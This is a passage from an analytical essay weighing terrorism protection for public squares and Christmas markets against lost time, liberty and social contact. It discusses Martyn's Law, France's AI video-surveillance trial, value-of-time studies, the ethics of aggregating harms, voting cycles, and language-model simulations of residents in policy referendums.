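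Official language may also affect how people feel. Germany's domestic intelligence service told journalists that Christmas markets face an "abstractly high" threat. Walsroder Zeitung explains that this means an attack is always possible, but there is no current sign of a specific plan. A visitor could easily notice the word "high" without realizing that the warning isn't about a specific plot.

Some organisers hide the protection. Knauth describes Christmas trees with two tonnes of concrete underneath, and Heilbronn uses planters certified to stop vehicles. A barrier that nobody notices neither frightens nor reassures anyone, so a city that mainly wants to calm people will get little for its money. Hiding barriers may reduce displacement, because an attacker who sees concrete blocks can choose another crowd, while one who mistakes a barrier for decoration may drive into it. But a visible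 barrier may persuade some attackers to give up altogether, and nobody knows whether more would give up or go elsewhere.

### Britain's size thresholds

Baden-Württemberg's interior minister, Manuel Hagel, says every Christmas market in the state has its own security plan, even those on village squares. Britain has taken a different approach in the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, also known as Martyn's Law. It is named after Martyn Hett, who died at Manchester Arena and whose mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for the law.

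What the Act requires depends mainly on how many people the operator can reasonably expect at the same time.

| People expected at once | What the person responsible must do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Nothing under the Act |
| 200 to 799 (premises only) | Register, and have procedures for evacuating people, moving them to safety indoors, locking the doors and warning them |
| 800 or more (premises and some events) | All of this, plus measures to make an attack less likely or less harmful, with a written assessment |

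The middle group doesn't have to buy barriers. The government estimated the average cost at about £330 a year for these premises and about £5,000 for the larger ones. An event comes under the Act only if at least 800 people are likely to be there at once and staff check tickets, passes or payment at the entrance. An open-air market that anyone can walk into would therefore usually be exempt, however large it is.

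That exemption protects the freedom to hold open events, but it doesn't match the danger, since a lorry can hit a crowd whether or not people have tickets. The thresholds could also distort plans. If an AI planner tries to avoid the larger duty, it may cap an event at 799 people, or drop the ticket check that organisers would have used to count the people inside.

For everything above the threshold, the Act requires only what is "reasonably practicable", a long-standing phrase in British safety law. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and that an employer can refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test therefore favours safety without giving it unlimited weight.

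The test gives sensible results for the invented market. At the average risk for a German Christmas market, the seasonal barriers would cost 150 times what they save, which is grossly disproportionate under any interpretation of the term. The strengthened planters would cost only about three times what they save, so a regulator could reasonably require them.

However, the test traditionally counts only the sacrifice made by whoever has the duty. If a gate costs the organiser little but makes half a million visitors wait, most of the loss falls on the visitors, whose time the organiser has no clear obligation to weigh. Guidance could fix this by having operators record delays and lost access alongside their own costs.

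The Act became law on 3 April 2025, and the government promised at least 24 months to prepare, so its duties won't apply before April 2027. No one knows yet whether small venues will manage them easily or cut back on events. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards, will enforce the duties. It can fine operators of the larger premises up to £18 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so some may do far more than is reasonable to avoid a fine.

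### Cameras instead of barriers

AI video analysis seems to offer protection with no queues or detours. France's trial of it around the 2024 Paris Olympics covered eight kinds of detection and excluded facial recognition. An official committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, evaluated the trial and found that the results varied a great deal with the type of detection, the place and the position of the cameras:

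- Software did best at spotting people or vehicles that entered a closed area or moved in the wrong direction.
- Results for crowd density were mixed, partly because the software had trouble counting when there were many people.
- Detection of abandoned objects was poor. At the national railway company, 62% of 270 alerts were false, and staff considered only 21 relevant.
- The trial produced little of use on crowd surges, people who had fallen, fires and weapons.

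In the successful tasks, an operator can draw a line on the picture, and the software only has to detect when something crosses it. To recognise an abandoned bag, the software has to infer that nobody is coming back for it, which is difficult even for a person. Image models have improved a lot since 2024, so these error rates are probably out of date. Newer software would need a new trial in the same sort of crowded station.

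Even with a very accurate system, most attack alerts would be false alarms. If 3,000 markets each had one false alarm a day over a 30-day season, their operators would check 90,000 false alarms a year. With one market attack every five years, they would check about 450,000 false alarms for each real attack, and would find it hard to stay alert.

Better software also can't give a person time to react. The Magdeburg attack lasted only about a minute. If an operator takes 20 seconds to check an alert and call out a warning, a third of the drive is over, and the people in front of the car still have to hear the warning and move. The software could raise a bollard by itself, but a false alarm might then stop an ambulance. Cameras are therefore a poor substitute for a barrier against vehicles.

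Cameras could be a good way to check the barrier. Software could compare each entrance with the approved plan every few minutes and alert someone if a chain is missing or a van is in the wrong place. A gap like the one at Magdeburg may exist for hours before anyone uses it, leaving plenty of time to close it. The cameras can point at the barrier instead of at people's faces. Counting the crowd could also prevent a crush like the one at the Love Parade, if the software works at the densities where counting matters most.

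France's trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension down that April because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then proposed running the trial until the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

Opponents such as La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, object to the surveillance itself. People can cross a monitored square without slowing down, but software analyzes how they move, and the police could later use it to detect something else. The software is most likely to flag people who sleep outdoors or sit in one place for hours as unusual. Some people will stay away from a demonstration if they think software is monitoring them, even when it can't identify them.

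Supporters can fairly defend software that counts people by replying that French operators were already watching the same cameras, and that an alert about a crowded platform does not identify anyone. This defence is much weaker for software that judges behaviour, because software can monitor every screen at once, while a human operator can watch only a few. An AI planner that measures freedom only in barriers, checks and detours will record no loss from cameras and will recommend them everywhere. It needs a separate score for privacy, and the city has to decide how much walking time privacy is worth.

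### What a festival is worth

How much these losses matter depends on how much festivals benefit people. The best evidence that they do comes from a religious gathering in northern India. In *Participation in Mass Gatherings Can Benefit Well-Being* (2012), Tewari and colleagues surveyed 416 pilgrims before and after they spent a month at the Magh Mela, a Hindu festival on the Ganges, along with 127 similar people who stayed at home. The pilgrims' well-being improved relative to the others, even though they had lived for weeks in tents in the cold and noise. However, they had chosen to go, so they may have been the people most likely to benefit, and a month of devotion has little in common with an hour at a market.

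Páez and colleagues (2015) studied folk marches and demonstrations in Spain and found that people gained more from taking part when they felt emotionally in step with the crowd. If this feeling caused the gains, planners would have reason to worry about half-empty events as well as cancelled ones, but cheerful people may just find it easier to feel part of a crowd.

Research from Mexico complicates the case for festivals. Each town there celebrates the day of its patron saint, and *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* (Montero and Yang, 2022) compares towns whose festival falls in the planting or harvest season with towns whose festival falls at another time. Towns chose their saints long ago, mostly for reasons unrelated to farming, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. Towns with a festival during planting or harvest had lower household incomes and were less developed.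 Montero and Yang think these festivals take money and labour away from farming when it needs them most, which keeps farms less productive and slows the move into other kinds of work.

Every town in the comparison had a festival, so the differences in income reflect the festival's timing rather than its existence. A badly timed festival can greatly reduce a town's income, and the loss can last for generations. The towns with badly timed festivals were also more religious and had more social capital, meaning the trust and ties that help people cooperate, which may be why they never moved the date. An AI planner that looked only at income would therefore cancel a festival that holds the town together, and one that relied only on a survey of residents would miss how much income they lose.

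German Christmas markets don't take people away from a harvest, and many traders earn much of their year's income at them. But the Mexican result is still a reason not to give every festival the same positive score. A planner should ask what people would otherwise be doing that day, and whether a different date or street would keep most of the celebration at a lower cost. Moving a market to a square that already has strong planters might save more money than any change to the barriers, if its visitors would follow.

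## Weighing many small losses of freedom against rare deaths

The break-even probabilities for the market square so far include what the city pays for a barrier but not the time people lose queuing at it or walking round it. Governments already put a monetary value on travel time, because faster journeys are usually the main benefit of a new road or railway, and an AI planner can apply the same value to time lost to a barrier.

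### What an hour is worth

The value of travel time is what people would pay to make a journey shorter. Researchers usually estimate it by asking travellers to choose between imaginary trips. Someone who would pay €1 to save five minutes values an hour at €12 or more. Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, offered such choices to more than 9,700 people. On average, people valued saving an hour of walking at €11.84, and those walking to work valued it at €15.89. The Netherlands had no national value for walking before then, and most of its other values have fallen since 2010, according to KiM Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis' *New values of travel time, reliability and comfort in the Netherlands* (2024).

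Lost time enters the break-even formula as a second yearly cost. If people lose H hours a year and each hour is worth v, then:

Break-even probability = (C + H × v) ÷ (L × r)

Plan B (the seasonal barriers) adds 2 minutes to each of 500,000 visits, and Plan C (the permanent wall) adds 6 minutes to each of 8,000 crossings a day. In the table, each lost hour counts as €12.

| Choice | Hours lost a year | Value of lost time | Break-even without lost time | Break-even with lost time |
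|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers instead of an open square | 16,700 | €0.2 million | 1% | 1.4% |
| Wall instead of an open square | 292,000 | €3.5 million | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Wall instead of barriers | 275,300 more | €3.3 million more | 5% | 38% |

The time people lose to the wall is worth three and a half times what the city pays for the wall. The city would have to expect an attack every two or three years to justify choosing the wall over the barriers.

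The €12 figure is uncertain, but the wall does badly at any plausible value. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), the British guidance on these values, recommends testing values for leisure trips 60% above and below the standard figure. Over that range, the threshold runs from 1.2% to 1.6% for the barriers and from 4% to 11% for the wall. The guidance also doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport. If a minute in a security queue is as unpleasant as a minute at a bus stop, the wall's threshold rises to about 13%.

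Where people walk matters as well as how long they walk. In the Dutch results, a minute on a pavement beside a 50 km/h road counts for 43% more than a minute on a path without cars. Suppose someone who used to walk for 5 minutes through the square now walks for 11 minutes beside such a road. Their walk is 6 minutes longer, but the loss would be equivalent to 9 extra minutes of walking in average conditions.

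People with higher incomes will pay more to save time, so a planner that used each district's own value of time would calculate that barriers cost least where poorer people walk. The Department for Transport avoids a similar bias in transport spending by using a national average value of time for journeys outside work.

### Whether two minutes count at all

In some surveys, people put almost no value on very small time savings. Oxera's *Savings in travel time* (2010), by the economist Chris Riley, cites British data in which savings of less than five minutes were worth close to nothing. If small losses of time were valued the same way, the delay under Plan B would barely count.

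Riley gives two reasons to count small savings anyway. First, if ten minutes are worth 5p each on average but the first five are worth nothing, the other five must be worth 10p each, and it is hard to see why they should be. Second, ignoring small changes makes the result depend on how a city divides up its projects. A council could add a bag check one year, a barrier the next and a narrower gate the year after, each delaying people by two minutes. A planner that ignored short delays would score all three as harmless, although together they delay people as much as the wall does.

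Riley also raises the best objection to this view, that a government has little business counting a benefit people say they don't notice. Surveys can't settle the matter, because the value of a minute depends on how large a change the researchers ask about. The British value assumes a change of ten minutes, which Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025) call an arbitrary choice in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*. They add that people may weigh lost time more heavily than saved time, and that the British figure averages the two. It may therefore be too low for barriers, which only take time away, although the Dutch researchers found hardly any difference. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2013) propose looking again at what travellers actually do, in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel*.

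Some people will stop crossing the square. Suppose the wall cuts crossings from 8,000 a day to 6,000. Transport economists normally count each abandoned trip at half the delay, because some of these people nearly kept crossing and others barely wanted to cross. The daily loss is then 700 hours instead of 800. This is a reasonable estimate of the loss to the people who stay home, but it leaves out the loss to anyone else who would have gained from the trip, such as a friend they were going to visit.

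### What people say they would trade

Time is only one of the things people give up for security. Surveys have also tried to put a price on privacy and liberty.

In spring 2002, about seven months after 9/11, Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked just under 100 Harvard law students about airport searches (*Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, 2003). An airport could search everyone, which would delay all passengers, or only those who matched a profile based partly on race and national origin. Half the students were told that the profile would not single them out. Of these, 45% favoured profiling if it saved them 10 minutes in the queue, and 74% if it saved them an hour. So more than a quarter of them would not accept the profiling of other people to save themselves 10 minutes, but would accept it to save an hour.

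The other half read that the profile would single them out. Their support rose only from 50% to 56% with the delay. In this group, 63% to 66% of white students accepted being searched, compared with 25% to 38% of nonwhite students, of whom there were only 16.

Potoglou, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying individuals' trade-offs between privacy, liberty and security*, used a larger sample and more detailed choices. In 2008 they showed 2,058 British internet users sets of three imaginary rail journeys with different cameras, checks, guards, queues and surcharges. Each journey also listed how many terrorist plots the authorities would disrupt. On average, people would pay £3.13 to cut a security queue from 13 minutes to 1, or about £15.65 an hour, and £2.41 for a station that scanned everyone.

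Respondents disagreed widely, which these averages don't show. The extra wait each group would accept for a measure is the survey model's weight on that measure divided by its weight on a minute of queuing.

| Measure | Group | Extra wait accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning everyone, instead of no checks | Women, and men educated below A-level | 11 minutes |
| | Men educated to A-level or above | 3 minutes |
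| Face-recognition cameras, instead of ordinary ones | People unconcerned about liberty | 8 minutes |
| | People concerned about liberty and educated beyond A-level | 1 minute |
| Police, armed police and soldiers, instead of rail staff alone | Blue-collar workers | 3 minutes |
| | White-collar workers who don't read conservative newspapers | Would wait 3 minutes to avoid them |

The average traveller would pay 28p for the police and soldiers, but an AI planner that used this figure would be combining the preferences of travellers who want soldiers at the station with those of travellers who want them removed.

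It is also unclear why people would pay £2.41 for scanners. The model accounts for disrupted plots separately, so this is the amount they would pay even if scanners stopped no extra plots. They may have valued the reassurance, or doubted that scanners would make no difference. The survey also didn't give the ticket price, and £2.41 is a much larger surcharge on a £15 fare than on a £179 one.

### How the question and the news change the answer

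Simple opinion polls are worse because their answers can't help a planner choose between two plans. Potoglou and colleagues cite a British survey in which 71% called compulsory identity cards "a price worth paying" for security, without being told how much security the cards would provide. In the rail survey, 96% said it was important to protect their personal information, and 96% said the same about acting against security risks.

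Promises of complete safety also distort the answers. The typical law student would pay $20 more per ticket to halve the risk of an attack on an aircraft. Eliminating the risk is twice as large a reduction, so it should be worth about $40, but the typical answer was $50. The students' estimates of next year's deaths were also about the same whether the question covered only attacks on aircraft or all terrorism. Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that students who expected more deaths were no more willing to accept profiling. Their answers seem to reflect their opinion of profiling rather than how much liberty they would give up for a given reduction in risk.

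Recent attacks make people more willing to give up liberty, at least for a while. Just after 9/11, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40% said so. A city that surveyed its residents in the month after an attack could therefore build a permanent wall because of opinions that later fade. It couldn't correct for this by asking people what they used to think. More than half of respondents in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (2005) said their estimate of the risk had not risen after 9/11, which is hard to believe given how governments and insurers reacted.

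*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan and colleagues), a much larger set of surveys conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic, found a similar pattern. People who felt more at risk from the disease were more willing to give up rights, and disadvantaged groups were generally less willing than others.

A city could still learn from running a survey like the rail study for its own square, at a quiet time and again a year later. RAND's *Security, At What Cost?* applied the method to major public events such as an Olympic opening ceremony, and *Trade-off Across Privacy, Security and Surveillance in the Case of Metro Travel* (Patil, Potoglou and colleagues, 2014) applied it to metro passengers across Europe. The city's results would describe that city at that time, so a planner shouldn't apply them to another.

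### What contact between neighbours is worth

Most surveys of this kind leave out social contact, so planners have to estimate its value from research on its effects. The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis of more than 500 studies by Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), which found less prejudice among people who had more contact with another group. FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory* puts the average difference at about 0.43 standard deviations, which means the average person with contact is less prejudiced than about two thirds of people without it. But only 5% of the studies were experiments, so the difference may arise because tolerant people seek out more contact. The Belfast surveys left the same possibility open.

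Paluck, Green and Green reviewed only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects later, and found 27. In a draft abstract, which Gelman (2017) quotes in *The Other Side of the Night*, they agree that contact typically reduces prejudice but report substantially weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice. None of the studies measured racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25, who make up most of the people crossing a city square. Later field experiments still tend to find benefits from contact, but Lowe (2025) warns in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered* that the evidence as a whole shows signs of selective analysis and of unpublished studies that found no effect.

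Salma Mousa's trial in Iraq, *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), comes closest to testing contact across the sort of division a wall creates. She organised football leagues for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and randomly assigned some teams extra Muslim players and the others extra Christian ones. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. They were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not change consistently.

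So contact can change how people treat those they meet, with less effect on how they treat everyone else. The effect also depends on the kind of contact. *Types of Contact* (2021), a trial with cricket leagues in India, found that playing on the same team led to more friendships between castes, while playing against each other generally reduced contact between castes. People who pass in a square are neither teammates nor opponents, and no trial shows how many such encounters it takes to have an effect.

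The studies measure prejudice in standard deviations or count who joins a team, and nobody has agreed how many euros either is worth. A planner can work backwards instead, as with the probability of an attack. Suppose one crossing in a hundred leads to a conversation between people from the two neighbourhoods, and the wall ends all 29,200 of these a year. Each conversation would have to be worth €120 for this loss to match the €3.5 million of lost time. If the city widened the gates and cut the delay to 30 seconds, less time would be lost, and €10 per conversation would be enough to match it. Councillors may find it easier to say whether a conversation between neighbours is worth more than €10 than to choose a weight for "contact".

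### Whether small losses can outweigh a death

The calculations above add up many small losses and compare the total with a few deaths. Some philosophers think this is wrong even if every number is correct.

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends the view that enough small harms can outweigh a death. A lower speed limit on American highways would save lives, and its main drawback would be that many drivers arrived slightly later. Most people don't think the government has a duty to lower it. Norcross concludes that we already accept some deaths for the convenience of enough people. He also argues in small steps. One death seems less bad than a very large number of slightly lesser injuries, and each of those seems less bad than a very large number of injuries that are slightly less serious still. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that one death is less bad than some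 very large number of headaches. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

T. M. Scanlon gives a counterexample in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can either interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes to free him now, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching. In his view, people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. The rescuers should therefore compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer's is nearly as strong as his.

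Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He lets smaller losses add up against a death only if each is serious enough that someone could reasonably choose to avoid it rather than save a stranger's life. Nobody could reasonably let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. But a person might reasonably refuse to lose a limb to save a stranger, so enough lost limbs could outweigh one. One drawback is that the right choice between two options may depend on whether a third is available, so a planner that gives each plan a fixed score can't follow the rule.

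A two-minute delay at a Christmas market clearly fails Voorhoeve's test. The wall is a harder case, because someone who crosses the square to and from work 230 days a year loses 46 hours annually, or about 19 full days over a decade, and might reasonably object to losing that much. An AI planner that records only the delay per crossing would miss this, so it should add up each person's losses over a year before anyone judges them trivial.

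### The reply from prior risk

Jones is already in pain, while nobody at a market knows who will be attacked, or whether anyone will be. A planner can therefore defend the open square without claiming that convenience outweighs a death. Before any attack, each visitor may reasonably accept a tiny risk to save a little time.

The figures for an ordinary German market support this reply. If an attack would kill ten people and has a 1 in 15,000 chance of happening each year, a market with 500,000 visits a year would have about one death per 750 million visits. That is similar to the risk of driving about 300 metres in Germany, where there are roughly four road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. The barriers would halve the risk. At €8 million per death, that reduction is worth about half a cent to each visitor, while the two minutes are worth 40 cents. A visitor who refused the barriers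 on these terms would be accepting a risk to herself, which is very different from leaving Jones under the equipment.

Scanlon's supporters can object that somebody will eventually die, and that no complaint could be more serious than that person's. If Germany had 3,000 markets of this size and put Plan B around all of them, it would prevent about one death a year. Visitors would lose 50 million hours a year, or about 5,700 years of waiting for each life saved, and the barriers would cost €1.5 billion. The country would save far more than one life by spending the same money on safer roads or hospitals. So even someone who gives no weight to the queues has a good reason to reject the barriers.

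When an attack is more likely, each life saved takes less of visitors' time. If the chance of an attack were 1.4% a year, which is Plan B's break-even point, each life saved would take about 27 years of visitors' time, less than many victims would have had left to live.

### When the risk falls on one group

The reply from prior risk works only if the people who face the danger are also the ones who save time. When attackers target a particular group, as they often do, the people in danger may not be the ones who save time.

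Suppose a synagogue with 300 members stands on a busy street, and the chance of an attack that would kill ten of them is 1 in 1,000 a year. Barriers would halve the risk but delay each of 5,000 regular passers-by by one minute a day. (Again, the figures are invented.)

| | Each person | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Members: lower risk of death | €133 a year | €40,000 a year |
| Passers-by: lost time | €73 a year | €365,000 a year |

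The total is nine to one against the barriers, even before counting their cost to the city. But each member has nearly twice as much at stake as each passer-by, even after allowing for how unlikely an attack is. A planner that adds everything up would leave the synagogue unprotected, while one that compares people individually, as Scanlon proposes, would protect it. It would be unfair to tell the members that they accepted the risk in exchange for a quicker walk, because most of the time saved goes to other people. The table also leaves out the everyday freedom members lose if they are too frightened to gather.

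The problem is milder at the market, where a stallholder who works 300 hours a season faces 150 times the risk of someone who visits for two hours. The stallholder's risk is still only about 1 in 5 million a season, which doesn't justify expensive barriers, but the difference is a reason to ask stallholders separately from visitors. The reply is also weaker after a specific threat, because the people in danger are then much easier to identify.

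An AI planner can detect such conflicts by reporting both the total yearly loss under each plan and the largest yearly loss to any one person. For the synagogue, it should then look for a design that avoids the choice, such as posts along the kerb that stop a car without slowing pedestrians.

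## Whose preferences should count, and how AI systems gather them

Posts along the kerb would let a city protect a synagogue's members and keep the pavement open to people walking past. Often no design serves both groups, and the result then depends on whose preferences the planner counts.

### Who has a claim on the square

People who live beside a barrier see it every day and would be among the first to suffer if it failed. They also know things that no dataset contains, such as the corner where trouble usually starts. But other people pay for most of the barrier and take most of the detours around it. If planners consulted only those who live beside it, they could get an answer very different from the wider public's. In Belfast, for example, people who live further from the peace walls are keener to remove them.

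A citywide vote includes everyone who pays and treats them as equals, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose 120,000 residents rarely visit the market square but would each pay €2 a year for the peace of mind a permanent wall (Plan C) would bring. The 4,000 people who commute across the square would each lose 46 hours a year, worth about €550. The wall would win the vote by thirty to one, even though its supporters would gain €240,000 a year and its opponents would lose €2.2 million.

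The market depends on visitors and traders, and an attack would harm them directly. Visitors from other towns have no vote, but they can spend the evening elsewhere if they dislike the barriers. Traders are well placed to notice when a gate drives customers away. A planner should be careful with their figures, though, because money that people don't spend at the market may go to a restaurant two streets away, so the city as a whole may not lose income even when the trader does.

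People shut out by a barrier have perhaps the strongest complaint, since they lose a route or a meeting place for the sake of someone else's safety. They may live in the next neighbourhood, so a survey of local households will miss them. This group is hard to define, because anyone might want to cross a square one day, including an attacker. A city can still interview the people who use the square now, wherever they live.

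Future residents will have to live with whatever the city builds, but nobody can ask them what they want, so anybody can claim to speak for them. They may also be glad of the protection. Their interests count most against plans that are hard to undo. A later council can leave seasonal barriers (Plan B) in storage much more easily than it can demolish a wall.

Security experts can work out whether a planter would stop a lorry, and they may have seen intelligence they can't publish. A vote among residents would be useless for answering such questions. But expertise in barriers isn't enough to judge how much contact between neighbours is worth giving up for one. Experts also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack and almost never for a detour.

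A city can collect these claims separately, asking experts how much risk a plan removes and regular users what they would lose, and then leave the decision to an elected council. The council still has to decide what to do when a majority wants the wall and a minority bears most of the burden.

### Majorities that buy safety with other people's freedom

After 9/11, many people said that governments had to strike a new balance between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this idea in *Security and Liberty* (2003). He argues that most people may give up very little liberty and be made safer by the much greater loss of liberty among members of a minority who resemble the suspects. The word "balance" is misleading in that case because it suggests that each person gives up some liberty in return for some security.

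An average can hide how unevenly a burden falls. Suppose guards at the wall's gates wave most people through in 10 seconds, but question 500 of the 8,000 people who cross each day for 5 minutes each. The average delay is a mild-sounding 28 seconds. But if the guards always pick young men from one neighbourhood, those men could lose 5 minutes on nearly every crossing. Choosing 500 people at random would produce the same average and spread the burden across everyone. It might also catch fewer attackers if the guards' suspicions are better than chance, but the city would need evidence that they are.

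Waldron asks for such evidence in general, because people may welcome a harsh measure mainly for the comfort of seeing the government do something. He also warns that a state can misuse the powers it gains, so giving up liberty to reduce one danger may create another.

Defenders of the gate can reply that an attack might kill members of the minority too, and that nearly every public project, such as a new tram line, burdens some people more than others. This is a fair reply, but a tram line doesn't treat anyone as a suspect. Their argument would be more convincing if the people the guards stop also supported the checks, so a planner should report those people's answers separately.

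### When everyone agrees and someone's liberty still loses

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that deciding by unanimous agreement can conflict with personal liberty. His example involved a scandalous novel, but the same conflict can arise over a fence.

Suppose a city can offer one free fence to either of two neighbours, Ann or Ben. Ann dislikes fences, but would rather take the fence herself than see Ben retreat behind it. Ben likes fences, but thinks Ann is careless and needs the fence more than he does.

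| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | No fence | Fence in Ann's garden |
| Second choice | Fence in Ann's garden | Fence in Ben's garden |
| Third choice | Fence in Ben's garden | No fence |

If people decide about their own gardens, Ann refuses the fence and Ben accepts it. But both would rather have the fence in Ann's garden than in Ben's. A planner that acts on this agreement puts the fence in Ann's garden, even though she refused it. Building no fence overrides Ben's choice about his own garden. Every option therefore either overrides someone's decision about their own garden or rejects a change that both neighbours want. Sen proved that no rule can avoid this for every possible set of preferences.

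One response is a deal in which Ann takes the fence and Ben goes without. But somebody would have to enforce it, perhaps by checking Ben's garden for years. Sen later suggested instead that people who respect each other's liberty may not want all their own wishes to count. Ann can have an opinion about Ben's garden and still think her opinion should not count.

The paradox gives a planner a reason to ask why people like a plan. Someone may rate the wall highly because they fear an attack, or because it would keep the next neighbourhood's teenagers away. The second reason is a preference about how other people live, and a planner that simply adds up satisfaction scores will count it in full. The paradox doesn't show that each person should control part of a public square, because a square is shared, unlike a private garden.

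### Wishes that a wall has shaped

People's wishes also depend on what they have had to live with. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, a wish shaped by the limits on what someone can have. Elster asks why a just society should satisfy people's wants if a lack of options produced those wants. Someone who grew up beside a wall may say they have no interest in the other side, so asking people can understate what they lose because of a wall, just as counting crossings can.

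Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city may have learned from experience to prefer the city, and moving back to the village won't necessarily change their mind. An adaptive preference, however, tends to reverse when the options change. A city could therefore open a gate for a few months and ask the same people again. If many who had no wish to cross now want the gate to stay open, their first answers didn't reliably show what they were losing because of the wall.

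A council could easily abuse this argument to dismiss any inconvenient answer, by telling residents that they only want the wall because they are used to it. Some of them may want it because they remember an attack, which is learning in Elster's sense. The views of people who have never lived beside a barrier are also shaped by their circumstances, and they may underestimate how much a barrier helps those who have one. If planners suspect that a preference is adaptive, they have good reason to run a trial, but not to discount anyone's vote.

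### Why a vote may not settle it

Even if the city agrees on who should vote, the vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the plans for the square.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily walkers | A: open square | B: seasonal barriers | C: permanent wall |
| Market regulars | B: seasonal barriers | C: permanent wall | A: open square |
| People who dislike half measures | C: permanent wall | A: open square | B: seasonal barriers |

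Suppose two thirds of voters prefer plan A to plan B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever plan the council chooses, a majority would rather have another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the council votes on the plans in pairs, the order of the votes decides the result. If A faces B first, A wins but then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins but then loses to A, and if A faces C first, C wins but then loses to B. An AI planner that shows residents two plans at a time could therefore unintentionally determine the winner by the order in which it shows them.

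The cycle can remain even when the groups differ in size, as it does if they make up 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, in the order of the table. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the plan with the fewest first choices, here the wall, and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. The open square then beats the barriers by 65% to 35%, although 60% of voters prefer the wall to the open square. Under a system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the barriers win with the same ballots. Because the counting rule can change the winner, the city has to choose it before seeing the ballots.

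Cycles can't arise if everyone judges the plans on a single scale. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a majority winner exists if voters can place the options along one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, though an even number of voters may produce a tie. The plans for the square could be placed in the order A, B, C, from most open to most protected. The first two groups fit this pattern, but the third doesn't because it ranks the middle plan last. If its members ranked the plans C, B, A instead, the barriers would beat both alternatives by two to one.

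People can have sensible reasons for preferences that don't fit on the line. Someone may think that seasonal barriers make the market look dangerous without stopping a determined attacker, so the city should either build a proper wall or leave the square alone. Offering more plans makes a clear winner less likely. If a large electorate ranked three plans at random, no plan would beat all the others about 9% of the time. With ten plans, this would happen nearly half the time, and a planner can generate hundreds. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures are only a rough warning, but they are a reason to put a short list of clearly different plans to a vote.

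### Simulated residents

Asking thousands of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers instead ask simulated residents, which are language models told to answer or vote as a particular kind of resident would.

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) used language models to simulate a referendum on public transport in Chicago and Houston. Each of the 27 policies combined one of three fares, one of three sales-tax rates and one of three fees for drivers. In Chicago, each of the city's 77 community areas had one simulated resident, who ranked up to five policies, and an instant runoff decided the winner. A conventional transport model supplied travel times and costs. It also calculated which policy would give travellers the greatest total benefit, but the voters didn't see that result.

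| City and language model | Sales tax in the winning policy | Sales tax in the transport model's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, GPT-4o | 1% in all ten rounds | 1.5% |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 | 0.5% in six rounds, 1% in four | 1.5% |
| Houston, GPT-4o | 0.5% in all ten rounds | 1.5% |

The winning policies had the same fares and driver fees as the transport model's best policy, but a lower tax. Yan and colleagues told the simulated residents to consider their income after taxes and fares, then the money left for non-essentials, and then how easily they could get around. Two of these three considerations are about money, which may have pushed the votes towards lower taxes, though real voters might well share this preference. Changing the language model also halved the winning tax in most Chicago rounds, even though the ballot was the same.

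The researchers did not compare the models' votes with those of real residents. They also gave each area one vote, although Chicago's largest area has roughly 40 times as many people as its smallest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so models current in late 2026 might vote differently. A city would still need answers from residents to find out whether the newer models' votes were more accurate.

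Other studies let simulated residents influence the plan itself. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, created 1,000 simulated residents for each of the two Beijing districts in Zheng and colleagues' tests, with ages, education and family sizes drawn from census data. They also included people whom planners often overlook, such as migrants who rent and elderly people living alone. In each neighbourhood, 50 residents discussed a draft plan while the others listened, with new speakers each round. After three rounds, a simulated planner revised the draft.

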